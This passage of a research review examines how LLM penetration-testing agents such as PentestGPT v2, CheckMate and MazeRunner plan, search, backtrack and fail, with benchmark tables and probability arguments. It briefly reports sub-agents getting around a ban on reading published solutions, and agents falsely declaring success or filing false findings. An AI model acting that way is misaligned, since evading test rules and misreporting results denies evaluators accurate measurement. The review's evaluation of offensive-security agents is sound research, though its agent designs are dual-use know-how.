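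Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one ARC-AGI-3 game with a scaffold hand-written for that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The knowledge that solved the first game came from the people who wrote the scaffold.

### Whether the ability belongs to the model

Arguably, the Provider Adapter only revealed what Astra could already do, since it contained no strategy for the games. A person who couldn't remember the last hour would do badly at most tasks. If keeping notes restored their performance, we wouldn't say the ability came from the notes. On this view, a low score with a poor scaffold is a measurement error. The Cybench results support this view, since scores there varied with the model and hardly changed with the scaffold.

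The opposing argument is that no model acts without a scaffold, so "what the model can do by itself" has no clear meaning for an agent. ARTEMIS did better than Codex when both used GPT-5. With Incalmo, ten quite different models each succeeded in most of the test networks, but none succeeded in any once the five high-level tasks were removed. A defender faces the whole system, and the damage is the same whichever part of it found the route.

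Both arguments assume that credit can be divided between the model and the scaffold, but the university results suggest that it often can't be. Claude Sonnet 4 scored only four points more than GPT-5 with CyAgent, while the ARTEMIS version with Claude sub-agents scored 42 points more than the GPT-5 version. Lin and colleagues attribute this larger gap to stronger models, although the higher-scoring version also changed supervisors between sessions. Either way, a scaffold that stops after two hours can hide a difference between models that would appear in a longer run.

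How much a result shows about a model's planning depends on the kind of help the scaffold gives. A scaffold that keeps the model's own notes and reasoning leaves the choice of actions to the model. Incalmo's route finder makes part of that choice, and a scaffold with a strategy for one game makes nearly all of it. The Provider Adapter seems mostly to keep notes and reasoning, so the 99.9% is mostly due to the model. Incalmo's 37 networks are due at least as much to its software as to the model.

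A better comparison would run several models with several scaffolds, in every combination, on tasks written after the scaffolds were finished. Each combination would need repeated attempts and the same limits on money and time, so that none scored higher just by spending more or running longer. The testers should also replace the model with a simple program that picks the next action at random or takes the scaffold's first suggestion. Singer and colleagues tried an attack system without a language model, which made little progress, but it used its own library of actions rather than Incalmo's. If Incalmo's software still captured most of its networks when the actions were picked at random, the model would have contributed almost no planning. If only the stronger models succeeded on new tasks, and they did so with any scaffold that preserved their memory, the ability would lie in the models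 rather than the scaffolds.

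## Recognising obstacles and judging whether to go on

ARTEMIS restarted its supervising model whenever that model marked its work as finished. This helps only if the model stopped too early, and an agent can just as easily make the opposite mistake of continuing with a hopeless approach. To avoid both mistakes, an agent must notice that a step has failed, find out why, estimate how much more effort the path will take, and decide whether to persist.

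An agent may recognise an obstacle but fail to work out its cause. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on a practice machine where the name of a file was also a password. The agent, an older version of PentestGPT with the open model Kimi K2.5, found the file but took its contents, a decoy, for the password. It saw that the login failed but never worked out why, and kept guessing for about ten more rounds.

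Failures are easier to notice in security work, where a machine can reject a wrong step, than in pure reasoning, where a wrong step looks like any other text. But often the machine returns nothing. A server that doesn't answer may be switched off, blocked, overloaded or waiting for a different kind of request. If a scan finds no flaw, there may be none, or the scan may have been poor. Telling these explanations apart takes further tests, which use tokens.

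Many agents don't look for the cause of a failure. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes agents that repeat a failed command with a slightly different prompt. VulnBot, a system of several cooperating agents, classifies each failure as a tool error or a strategy error and responds accordingly. The distinction matters because retrying can fix a mistyped command but not a correct command aimed at the wrong machine.

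*Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a task in which their preferred route first gave an ambiguous response. Trying again would have worked in one version of the task but not in another, where the response stayed ambiguous. In 20 runs with two Gemini 2.5 models, no agent tried that route again. Two runs failed before reaching the choice, and the other 18 succeeded, generally by switching to another route. Switching was sensible there, but the same habit would make a run fail on a network with only one way in.

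### Success declared too early, or missed

A tool that fails usually prints an error, but success is often less explicit, so the agent has to know what would count as proof. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), agents had to install analysis programs and run them on software projects. Some stopped once the program had printed its version number or processed a toy example instead of the project. One agent finished its analysis but never recognised the result, because an outdated status message convinced it that the environment had broken.

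Security agents make both errors too. *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) reports from VulnBot's failure logs that the model sometimes declared a stage complete when it had worked out how to attack but had not retrieved the flag. In other cases, it already controlled the machine but judged that the attack had failed, and the resulting detour roughly doubled the number of rounds.

*Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, by Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (September 2026), examines the component that makes this judgement, a validator that reads the output of each step and decides whether it succeeded. The validator runs on the same model as the attacking agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the validators' explanations from 0 to 1, and gave them 0.92 for caution when they declared a failure but only 0.70 when they declared a success. When a program started, some validators took that as proof that it had connected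 back to the attacker.

Neither diagnostic study measures how often agents wrongly declare success. Lohrasbi and colleagues had no human labels showing which verdicts were right, and Shao and colleagues scored only the evidence visible in each run. The closest figure is from the university network, where seven of ARTEMIS's 22 findings were invalid or duplicates, though duplicates aren't false successes. Capture-the-flag scores don't separate false claims of success from other failures.

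### Two hundred failed attacks

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, by Deng, Liu and colleagues (February 2026), is the broadest study of why security agents fail. They ran five existing systems (PentestGPT, AutoPT, PentestAgent, VulnBot and Cochise) with four models on three sets of targets. The first, XBOW, has 104 web tasks that typically need one to three steps. The second has 13 practice machines, which the agent must take over completely. The third, GOAD, is a simulated company network of five Windows machines, where a successful attack takes five to ten linked steps.

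Two researchers then read 200 failed runs, 40 from each system. They classified the causes separately and settled their disagreements by discussion.

| Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Missing tool or wrong command syntax | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| Forgotten findings | 18% |
| Premature commitment to one path | 16% |
| Endless reconnaissance | 12% |
| Broken chains of steps | 12% |

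The first two rows, 42% in all, are capability gaps, where the agent describes a correct approach but can't carry it out. The other 58% are failures of planning and of keeping track. In these runs the agent used its tools successfully but then lost a login it had found earlier, spent its effort on the first idea, explored without ever attacking, or completed separate stages without connecting them.

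The mix of failures changed with task length. Deng and colleagues report that better tools resolve 68% of failures on XBOW, while 79% persist on GOAD. The overall mix therefore depends on how many runs came from each set.

Their own experiments suggest that the 68% is too high. When they gave PentestGPT documentation for tools it had lacked, its XBOW score rose from 27% to 38%, which removed only about 15% of its failures. A full set of 38 tools with instructions later raised a plain agent's score from 54% to 68%, removing about 30% of its failures. Either those tools were still inadequate, or many failures that seemed to come from a lack of tools also had another cause.

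Deng and colleagues also argue that the differences between systems shrink as models improve, because much of the engineering compensated for weaknesses that newer models no longer have. On XBOW, the five systems scored between 27% and 39% with GPT-4o and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5. The gap between the highest and lowest scores halved relative to the lowest score, but shrank only from 12 to 9 percentage points. For the practice machines, the paper reports that the gap narrowed from two machines to one, but this excludes Cochise. Cochise compromised four machines with either model while the best system went from six to eight, so the gap between them grew from two machines to four.

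### A score for difficulty

According to Deng and colleagues, all the planning failures have one root, which is that agents can't judge during a run how hard a path is. An agent that can't distinguish a path of three steps from one of 30 doesn't know when to leave it. If it can't judge the strength of its evidence, it doesn't know when to stop exploring. Their own agent, PentestGPT v2, keeps its options as branches of a tree and computes a difficulty estimate for each:

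$$D=0.3\,H+0.3\,(1-E)+0.2\,C+0.2\,(1-S)$$

$H$ is the estimated number of remaining steps, rescaled so that the shortest open path gets 0 and the longest gets 1. $E$ is the average strength of the evidence along the path, from 0.3 for a guess to 1 for something verified, such as a working login. $C$ is the fraction of the context window in use, and $S$ is the fraction of attempts on this branch that have succeeded.

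If a path scores above 0.6, the agent gathers more information. If it scores below 0.3, the agent attacks, and in between the agent asks the language model to choose. For example, a path that has verified evidence throughout, is the shortest available and has succeeded half the time scores 0.16 when the context is 30% full, so the agent attacks. If the path were instead the longest and based only on guesses, it would score 0.67, and the agent would keep exploring. A general search rule, with a deduction for difficulty, picks which branch to work on next.

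The agent drops a branch that still scores above 0.8 after three attempts, though it may return if it finds a login that fits. Under the published scoring, the agent can't drop a branch this way early in a run. Even a guess counts as 0.3, so the first two terms add up to at most 0.51, and the total can pass 0.8 only when the context is more than 45% full. Until then, the deduction can make the agent less likely to choose a hopeless branch but can't remove the branch.

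The model itself estimates the number of remaining steps. In a pilot with 50 runs, GPT-4o's estimates were wrong by 4.2 steps on average, which is a lot when an attack takes five to ten. It was better at ranking paths by length, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (1 would be a perfect ranking), so the formula uses only relative lengths. The pilot is also some of the most direct evidence on the third ability, although GPT-4o is an old model.

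PentestGPT v2 solved up to 91% of the XBOW tasks, compared with 61% for the best earlier system. It took control of 12 of the 13 practice machines and four of the five GOAD machines, while the earlier systems managed at most nine and two. In a live competition, it also completed ten of 13 newly released machines that had no public solutions. But the earlier systems kept their own tools, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the difficulty estimate. The next table shows the results as Deng and colleagues added PentestGPT v2's parts one after another to a plain agent with GPT-5.2.

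| Agent | XBOW | Practice machines (of 13) | GOAD machines (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With the tool set | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With the tree and difficulty estimate as well | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With a separate memory as well | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The tools helped most on the short tasks and not at all on GOAD, as one would expect if planning limits the longer attacks. However, the last two rows each add only one machine on GOAD. The tree and the difficulty estimate were also added together, so the tree alone might explain their gain.

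A smaller test partly separates them. In 30 runs with GPT-4o, removing the deduction for difficulty lowered the share of completed subtasks from 73.8% to 68.4%, and doubling the deduction lowered it to 69.8%. Deng and colleagues chose the size of the deduction because it did best on those same runs, so the true benefit is probably smaller.

According to the paper's introduction, difficulty assessment cut planning failures from 58% to 27% and left capability gaps unchanged at 42%, but the paper describes no experiment behind these figures. The remaining 31% of runs presumably became successes, which would be a large effect if it were confirmed.

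The change in behaviour is better documented. On the practice machines, the original PentestGPT followed a path for an average of 12.4 steps before leaving it, while PentestGPT v2 left after 5.1. PentestGPT v2 also made 2.6 successful changes of path per machine, compared with 0.4 for the original. On one machine, the original tried 47 times to recover a password from its stored form and never considered another approach. PentestGPT v2 abandoned that approach and found a flaw in the login check that made the password unnecessary. It got the key fact from its library of documents, so it needed knowledge as well as the judgement to stop.

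An agent can also abandon a path too early. A machine called PlayerTwo used an undocumented custom protocol. PentestGPT v2 correctly identified the service but, after three failures, dropped the path it needed. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the score can't distinguish a path that is merely difficult from one that requires a new idea.

### Better models and the same obstacles

Deng and colleagues claim that better models alone don't remove the problem. In their final comparison, the older systems took over at most two GOAD machines, even with GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5 and extended reasoning.

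A result from May 2026 casts doubt on the need for their remedy. In *Cochise*, Happe and Cito (2026) tested a newer version of one of those older systems on the same network. The system has only 630 lines of code, and its planner hands tasks from a list to an executor one at a time, without estimating their difficulty. It took over all three of GOAD's domains (the administrative units of a Windows network) in three of five runs with each of two models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. This should include the machine that controls the network's root domain, which PentestGPT v2 never took over.

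A better model can't be the whole explanation, because Deng and colleagues had also run Cochise with Gemini 3 Flash and counted two machines. The two teams used different versions of Cochise, counted different things, and may have set different limits on each run. Still, an agent can evidently get through GOAD without calculating how hard each path is. It may need some other structure, since in a pilot by Happe and Cito, a simpler coding agent broke in but got no further.

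Planning failures still occur in strong models. Lovelace and colleagues also tested a newer, autonomous version of PentestGPT. With Claude Opus 4.8, it compromised three public practice machines in every valid trial, including two that the older version with Kimi K2.5 never finished. All three machines have published walkthroughs, so recall may have helped. They then ran this version three times with Claude Opus 5 on Enigma, a machine that requires a longer chain of steps. In each run, the agent used all 60 of its decisions without getting in. Almost all of the 56 to 59 tasks in each run were for exploring or testing, and the final records of two runs contain no attempt to break in.

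This is the endless reconnaissance that Deng and colleagues described, and forgetting doesn't seem to be the cause. The agent returned to the same two services 20 to 25 times per run, each time with new evidence and a slightly different question, and it never repeated a task with the same objective. Lovelace and colleagues had earlier added a memory of explored areas to both versions of PentestGPT, and neither improved. But their test used short targets, on which the newer version had not been losing track of anything, so it doesn't show whether memory helps on long ones.

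A difficulty estimate may not have helped on Enigma either, because PentestGPT v2 responds to a high score by exploring more. The claim about better models holds in a weaker form, which is that a frontier model can still fail to move from exploring to attacking. The evidence from GOAD suggests that it doesn't need a numerical estimate to make that move.

### Where the chain breaks

Shao and colleagues studied failures by experiment. In their main task, the agent had to find a particular value, complete some intermediate actions, and then use the value to get the final result. They measured its progress with ten checkpoints, counting only evidence that appeared in its output. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the value in only six of 15 runs and completed the task in five of those, so forgetting the value could explain at most one of its ten failures. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro completed all 15 runs.

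In some failed runs, the agent kept trying to get into a remote-login service instead of reading the web pages that led to the value. To test whether this confusion caused the failures, the researchers sent the agent a short message after its second command, telling it which services were websites and which was for remote login. In a matched run on an identical network, they sent an irrelevant message of the same length. The agent found the value in 83 of 87 runs with the hint and in 57 of 87 without it.

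In 32 of the 87 pairs, only one of the two runs found the value, and in 29 of these it was the run with the hint. If the hint made no difference, each such pair would be like a coin toss, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be

$$p=2\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{32}{k}\frac{1}{2^{32}}\approx 0.0000026$$

The effect reversed when the experiment was repeated unchanged with the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash. The newer model found the value in 90 of 91 runs with the irrelevant message, but in only 72 of 91 with the hint. Only 36% of the runs in which it found the value succeeded, compared with 98% for the older model. With the irrelevant message, the newer model succeeded in 44% of all runs and the older model in 64%. The study doesn't establish why the two models differed.

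A remedy built around one model's failures may therefore make a later model perform worse. This is a reason for caution about PentestGPT v2, although the settings that Deng and colleagues tuned with GPT-4o did carry over to three newer models.

The two diagnostic studies give very different impressions of how well models recover. In Shao and colleagues' second task, the preferred route could be blocked, but a fallback of six ordered actions remained open. All 30 runs with the two Gemini 2.5 models succeeded, whether or not the preferred route was blocked.

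Lohrasbi and colleagues had agents attack a simulated company network without defenders, in two scenarios with different starting points and chains of steps. Across three modes, the agent received an ordered list of subtasks from a human expert, wrote its own list, or received only the goal. The researchers kept the best run for each combination of model, scenario and mode, and five language models judged each one. The judges counted a change as meaningful adaptation only if the agent revised its assumption or strategy, or obtained something it had lacked. Rewording a command or switching tools did not count.

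For the four main models, 92 of 115 judgements found no meaningful adaptation. In the first scenario, the count was five of 20 when the agent had the expert's list, 15 of 20 when it had its own list, and 20 of 20 when it had only the goal. In the second scenario, it was 20 of 20 even with the expert's list, so a good breakdown of the task doesn't ensure that an agent recovers when a step fails.

To find where models struggled, the researchers also compared how many tokens, attempts and minutes different models spent on each of the expert's subtasks. For each subtask, they added up how far a model exceeded the group's average on each measure. The excess effort was concentrated in obtaining logins and moving between machines. This method can miss obstacles that all the models share, because a subtask that is equally hard for every model scores zero. In the second scenario, no agent given the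 expert's list reached the last three of the ten subtasks.

Agents repeatedly made the mistake of assuming that a login from one domain would work in another. When the login failed, they changed tools but kept the assumption. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in one run of the first scenario, where it abandoned a method of obtaining logins that wasn't working, tried another and reached the goal.

The gap between the two studies probably has to do with the tasks. Shao and colleagues had prepared a working fallback, whereas on the company network the agent had to work out which assumption was wrong and find an alternative. The 92 judgements are also language models' opinions of 23 selected runs, so they can't be used as a rate of failed recoveries.

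### When it pays to go on

*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested fairly directly whether agents give up too soon. It gave nine models 88 capture-the-flag tasks in reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. Of 852 failed runs, half ended because they reached the spending limit and a quarter because the agent gave up. Most of the rest reached a limit on planning rounds. Codex, here a version of GPT-5 specialised for code, gave up in 98% of its failures.

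When the researchers told Codex to keep trying, it solved only 10% to 15% of the tasks it had previously failed. Raising Claude Opus 4.7's budget from $3 to $5 per task let it solve four of the 28 tasks it had failed. The agents would probably have solved some of these tasks on a plain second attempt, since their results vary from run to run.

Codex was usually right to stop. It solved the smallest share of tasks, 45%, but each solved task cost $0.86, less than half as much as with any other model. Most solutions came quickly, 70% of them within two minutes. In failed runs the agent repeated commands and reread the whole program, while in successful ones it moved from analysis to writing a script that computed the answer. On the harder of the two task collections, the agent had recognised the program's core method in 76% of successful runs, compared with 46% of failed ones, and more time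 rarely helped it do so.

Stopping early had looked like a weakness on the university network, where OpenAI's coding agent quit in under 20 minutes and ARTEMIS kept finding things for hours. The targets may explain the difference, since a network of 8,000 machines nearly always offers another lead, while someone stuck on a single program has nowhere else to look.

### Categories that do not line up

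In the studies by Deng, Shao and Lohrasbi and their colleagues, where runs fail depends on the task, and a final score doesn't show it. All three also describe agents that changed the details of an approach but kept the wrong assumption behind it.

But they would classify the same failure differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash could use its tools but kept trying the remote-login service instead of leaving its first path, which fits the description of premature commitment, a planning failure. Yet a single piece of information usually fixed the problem, which is how Deng and colleagues identify a capability gap.

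Deng and colleagues count wrong commands as capability gaps, which should matter less in longer attacks. But in Lohrasbi and colleagues' second scenario, the judges blamed execution for the failures of three of the four main models when the agents wrote their own lists. That execution category also covers acting on the wrong machine or under the wrong identity, which Deng and colleagues might classify as losing track of the situation.

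The list of six causes also omits leaving a good path too soon, as PentestGPT v2 did on PlayerTwo. *MazeRunner* (2026), a paper on another penetration-testing agent, gives premature abandonment its own category. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which covers agents in general, separates stopping too early from failing to stop and from repeating earlier steps without reason.

One run can fit several categories, so reading more transcripts won't resolve these conflicts. Supplying one missing item at a time, such as a tool, a fact, a forgotten login or advice to move on, would show which of them changes the outcome. Shao and colleagues have done this convincingly for one obstacle in one task. When they tried to restore a forgotten value in the same task, only two of five pairs of runs got far enough to receive it, and those runs all succeeded with or without the reminder.

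## Searching among alternative paths

Search means producing alternative paths, choosing one to pursue, and using the result to decide what to try next. It overlaps with planning, since a classical planner searches through predicted states before acting. But an agent can also search without predicting anything, for example by trying every machine on a network in turn.

### Four forms of search

Suppose an agent in an authorised test has to reach an archive server. It could look for a staff login, look for a flaw in the server's software, or go through a neighbouring machine that the server trusts.

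In sequential retrying, the agent tries one route, sees it fail and tries again with the failure still in its context. It can learn from what went wrong, but the record of the failed attempt can also keep it working on the same idea.

In independent parallel attempts, testers start several copies of the agent that cannot see one another's work. This keeps a bad idea in one copy from spreading, but it also means the copies can't share useful discoveries. ARTEMIS's sub-agents were not independent in this sense, because one supervising model assigned all their tasks.

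Agents such as PentestGPT v2 use a program outside the model to keep an explicit tree of options. The program stores each option as a branch and records what happened there, so an untried route stays available even if the model has lost track of it.

An agent can also search within the model's reasoning. Before acting, it writes out possible routes, such as a login, a flaw or a neighbouring machine, then compares them and picks one. This has no effect on the network, but the model has to predict what each route would lead to, and it can lose an alternative once the text describing it leaves the context.

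Many agents combine these forms of search. A reasoning model may compare routes in its chain of thought, act on one and retry when that route fails, while testers run five copies of the whole agent.

### What more attempts are worth

If every attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With a 30% chance per attempt, three attempts succeed 66% of the time.

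The formula assumes that every task has the same chance. Suppose instead that the agent has a 60% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest. The average for a single attempt is still 30%, but three attempts now succeed on only

$$0.5\times(1-0.4^3)+0.5\times 0\approx 47\%$$

of the tasks. With ten attempts the two cases are further apart, at 97% and 50%, because no number of attempts helps with the impossible half. Whenever chances differ between tasks, repeated attempts achieve less than the average suggests. An average score therefore can't tell a tester what more attempts would bring, but success rates for each task can.

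An agent that retries sequentially and stops once it succeeds makes $1+0.7+0.49=2.19$ attempts on average in the first example, compared with three in parallel, though it may take longer. Its chance of success can also change between attempts. If the agent learns enough from its first failure to raise the chance on each later attempt to 50%, at least one of the three attempts succeeds 83% of the time. If it gets stuck on the failed idea and the chance on each later attempt falls to 10%, the figure is 43%.

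All these calculations assume that someone can recognise a success. A captured flag makes that easy, but ARTEMIS's false report of a login shows that other successes are harder to confirm.

### Which route to try first

When routes differ in cost, the order matters. Suppose one route has a 20% chance and costs 5 units, and another has a 60% chance and costs 30. The agent tries the second route only if the first fails, so the expected costs are

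$$5+0.8\times 30=29 \quad\text{(cheap route first)}$$

$$30+0.4\times 5=32 \quad\text{(expensive route first)}$$

The chance that at least one route works is 68%, whichever the agent tries first. In general, the agent uses the least effort if it starts with the route with the highest chance of success per unit of effort. Here that ratio is 0.04 for the route that takes less effort and 0.02 for the other. The rule assumes that failure on one route doesn't change the chance of success on the other.

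The estimates don't have to be very good. The lower-effort route should still go first unless its true chance of success is below 10%, and the wrong order adds only 3 units to the expected effort. A mistake would matter more if there were more routes, or if a dead end took much more effort.

A fixed budget can reverse the order in which the agent should try the routes. If an agent with only 30 units tries the 5-unit route first and fails, it has 25 left, which is too few for the other route. Starting this way gives it a 20% chance of success, whereas starting with the other route would give it 60%. A good choice therefore depends on the remaining budget as well as the odds.

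### From Tree of Thoughts to reasoning models

Before reasoning models existed, researchers built search around ordinary language models. In the best-known example, *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) took the idea from 1950s work on problem solving. They tested it with GPT-4 on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24.

To make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13, for example, the model proposes several first steps, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. A second prompt has the same model rate whether the remaining numbers can still reach 24, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program collects three ratings for each option, keeps the best five options and prompts the model for the next step from each. After three steps, one branch may contain a solution, such as (13 − 9) × (10 − 4).

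The experiment compared three of the four forms of search on 100 fairly hard games:

| Method | Form of search | Games solved |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | None | 4% |
| A direct answer, revised up to ten times | Sequential retrying | 27% |
| 100 chains of thought | Independent parallel attempts | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one option per step | Explicit tree | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five options per step | Explicit tree | 74% |

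The methods had unequal budgets, so the table is not a fair ranking. The retrying method also had the advantage of feedback from a program on whether each answer was correct.

The chance of success in the parallel attempts varied from game to game. If it had been 4% for every game, 100 attempts at each would have solved 98% of the games instead of 49%. Direct answers, written without a chain of thought, were right more often on a single attempt (7.3%), but 100 of them per game solved only 33% of the games because their successes were concentrated in fewer games. Someone who chose between the two methods by their single-attempt scores would have picked the worse one for 100 attempts.

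About 60% of the chains of thought had already failed after the first step, which helps explain why the tree did better. Neither version of the tree in the table ever returned to an option it had dropped, and the version that kept only one option per step still solved 45% of the games. Much of the gain therefore seems to have come from comparing options before committing to one. For crosswords, Yao and colleagues used a version that does backtrack. It follows the most promising branch until the model judges the position impossible, then returns to the previous choice.

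*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) notes that such systematic exploration takes a lot of computing power each time someone uses the model. The method also relies on the model's judgement, because the search drops a good branch if the model wrongly labels it "impossible".

Language Agent Tree Search extended tree search from written thoughts to an agent's actions, using feedback from the environment to help rate each branch. But backtracking is harder with actions. A program can return to an earlier position in a puzzle by restoring its text, but that won't unlock an account after failed logins or restart a crashed service on a live network. Unless testers can reset the network, the agent usually has to choose another route from the current state.

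Reasoning models made much of this outside machinery optional, because they compare and abandon alternatives within a single chain of thought, without a program controlling when they do so. But they lost the program's bookkeeping. In tests by Lu and colleagues, one model kept alternating between the same two attempts to make 24, which a simple list of combinations already tried would have prevented.

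### A classical planner that lists the options

*Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, December 2025) is the most literal attempt to restore that bookkeeping. Its agent, CheckMate, represents the target as a set of known facts and each option as an action with preconditions and effects, as in the classical definition of planning.

Because nobody knows what a scan will find until it ends, CheckMate leaves such effects open and runs in a cycle:

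1. The planner checks whether its actions can reach the goal from the known facts, and if they can, it carries out that sequence.
2. Otherwise, it lists every action whose preconditions hold.
3. A language model picks one action from the list, and an agent carries it out.
4. A program or a language model turns the output into new facts, which may make further actions possible.

CheckMate keeps untried actions on the list, so when one fails, the model chooses among the others. It has no separate rule for backtracking. The cycle ends when the agent reaches the goal or no actions remain. If none remain, CheckMate reports the target as unsolvable, though this only means that it has exhausted its own library of actions.

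The published procedure also never removes facts it has added. In the earlier example of the changed staff password, the planner would keep treating the old login as valid. This could cause serious problems over many hours on a large network, though it matters little in a short attack on one application.

Wang and colleagues tested CheckMate on 120 targets from Vulhub, a public collection of deliberately vulnerable applications, after hiding the targets' names. They compared it with four earlier security systems and three general coding agents, and recorded how far each got through 11 milestones. CheckMate gained an interactive session on the target, with at least ordinary user rights, in 88% of its attempts. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second, and the paper reports an advantage of over 20% in success rate for CheckMate. The other systems rarely got past finding or writing an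 exploit.

The savings in money and time were larger. On 20 targets that both systems could complete, CheckMate cost an average of $0.68 and took under eight minutes, less than half of Claude Code's cost and time. When each system made three attempts per target, CheckMate succeeded all three times on every target, and Claude Code did so on 75% of them. CheckMate's perfect result cannot cover all 120 targets, because it failed to gain a session in 12% of its attempts. The result describes consistency on targets that CheckMate could already handle.

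In one run that shows where the savings came from, CheckMate gained access after three steps, while Claude Code took 26. Claude Code abandoned two scans that had failed only because it lacked the necessary permissions, then wrote its own scanning scripts. It also left one attack unfinished to investigate another.

Whether the search explains CheckMate's advantage is less clear, because its actions come with largely ready-made commands, whereas Claude Code had to write its own. Wang and colleagues also tested two modified versions of Claude Code, one with a searchable library of specialised tools and one that kept a structured plan in a file. Both versions, the unmodified Claude Code and CheckMate all gained access to each of the 20 test targets at least once, but CheckMate was the cheapest and fastest. Neither modified version received the ready-made actions without the planner, so the comparison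 can't separate the effects of the actions and the planner.

### A graph of tasks and clues

*MazeRunner*, from August 2026, shares three authors with the CheckMate paper, but its agent, also called MazeRunner, has no fixed library of actions. A language model, the strategist, invents tasks as the attack goes on, and a program tracks them in a graph.

Each task in the first graph is linked to the tasks that must be done before it. A task can be waiting, ready, running, completed, failed or blocked. A second graph stores clues, such as a login or a file name, and links each clue to the task that produced it and to tasks that might use it. An agent called the executor carries out one task at a time.

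When a task fails or gives an unclear result, a reviewing model looks for the cause and distinguishes three cases. If the agent carried out the task incorrectly, the strategist corrects the mistake. If something was missing, the strategist adds a task to obtain it. If the whole route looks wrong, the program blocks every task that depended on the failed one, and the strategist returns to an earlier completed task and takes another branch. The clues stay available throughout. This system decides whether to backtrack by diagnosing the failure, whereas PentestGPT v2 drops a branch when its difficulty score gets too high.

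The test used ten practice machines from the training company Hack The Box, all released between February and April 2026. Each system had one run per machine, with a limit of 20 million tokens, and was not allowed to read published solutions.

| Model | System | Subtasks completed (of 149) | Machines entered (of 10) | Machines fully controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | MazeRunner | 71 | 6 | 2 |
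| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | PentestGPT v2 | 54 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code | 51 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | MazeRunner | 59 | 4 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | PentestGPT v2 | 55 | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Claude Code | 49 | 2 | 0 |

MazeRunner got further than PentestGPT v2 on six of the ten machines with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did no worse on the other four. With DeepSeek-V3.2, its whole advantage came from a single machine, and with only one run per machine, that difference could be due to chance.

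PentestGPT v2 did far worse here than in its own paper, where it took over 12 of 13 practice machines. The *MazeRunner* paper attributes this to contamination, because PentestGPT v2 could search the web and find published solutions to the machines. The choice of model may also have contributed, since some of the original tests used GPT-5.2. Sub-agents of the two rival systems got around the ban on published solutions at least twice, and the researchers then counted only the progress made before the leak.

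The researchers also counted how often each system opened more than one branch from the same point:

$$\text{breadth}=\sum_{v}\max(\mathrm{out}(v)-1,\,0)$$

Here $\mathrm{out}(v)$ is the number of branches that leave decision point $v$, so an attack that follows a single line scores zero. MazeRunner had the highest median, but the measure counts pointless branches as much as useful ones, so a high score does not show that the search was good.

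Tests that removed parts of the system give better evidence. On five machines, the full version with GPT-5.2 completed 73.5% of the subtasks. Without the stored tasks and clues, it completed 58.8% and used about 27% more tokens. Without the reviewer, it completed 51.5% and used over 80% more tokens. Working out why a route had failed seems to have mattered even more than remembering the alternatives. The tests may overstate these effects, because the researchers chose machines on which the full version had already succeeded.

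The systems also failed for different reasons. Planning errors appeared in 29% of MazeRunner's unsuccessful runs, compared with 55% for Claude Code and 68% for PentestGPT v2, and forgotten clues were also rarer. But faulty code or failed execution appeared in 53% of its unsuccessful runs, more than for either of the other systems. Its better search may have let it reach stages where writing a working attack was the main difficulty, but the researchers caution that this isn't a controlled result.

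A stored list of options doesn't ensure that the agent tries them in a good order. On a machine called Garfield, MazeRunner spent its effort on common attacks and never tried the unusual one that would have worked. The model seems to have ranked attacks by how often they appear in its training text. That ranking is a reasonable starting point on an unknown network, but after several failures the agent should give more weight to evidence from the machine itself.

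### How rare explicit backtracking is

Few published security agents describe anything like this. In their review of 100 peer-reviewed papers from January 2023 to March 2026, Nie and colleagues sorted the agents by how they plan:

| Planning style | Papers |
|---|---|
| Revising the next step after each observation | 80 |
| Splitting a large goal into smaller tasks | 22 |
| Backtracking after a failure | 4 |
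| Too little detail to tell | 16 |

A paper can fall under more than one heading, so the numbers add up to more than 100. They match the lists of papers the review cites for each style. Judging by their titles, only one of the four backtracking papers is about penetration testing; another is about finding flaws in compiled programs, and the other two are about defence and network monitoring.

Four per cent probably underestimates the share of agents that can change routes. The review counts only what papers describe, and an agent that revises its next step after every observation may return to an earlier idea without its developers naming this ability. The original PentestGPT, for example, keeps its tasks in a tree but is not among the four agents counted. The review also left out papers available only as preprints, the form in which much of the newest work appears. The count does show that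 researchers have rarely described backtracking as a component, let alone tested it separately.

### Whether a capable model still needs a search program

CheckMate's own comparison offers evidence against the need for an outside search program. Claude Code, which has none, got further than all the earlier security systems, including some that kept explicit trees or plans. According to Wang and colleagues, it ended stalled commands and tried something else, and it sometimes pursued two leads at once. Similarly, Cochise got through the GOAD network with only a plain list of tasks.

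*MazeRunner* concedes that sufficiently capable models can sometimes manage without elaborate outside planning. In its example, Kimi K3, a recent model working in its developer's coding agent, found attack routes missing from the official solutions. The paper gives no success rates for Kimi K3 and adds that such runs often need large and widely varying numbers of tokens and commands.

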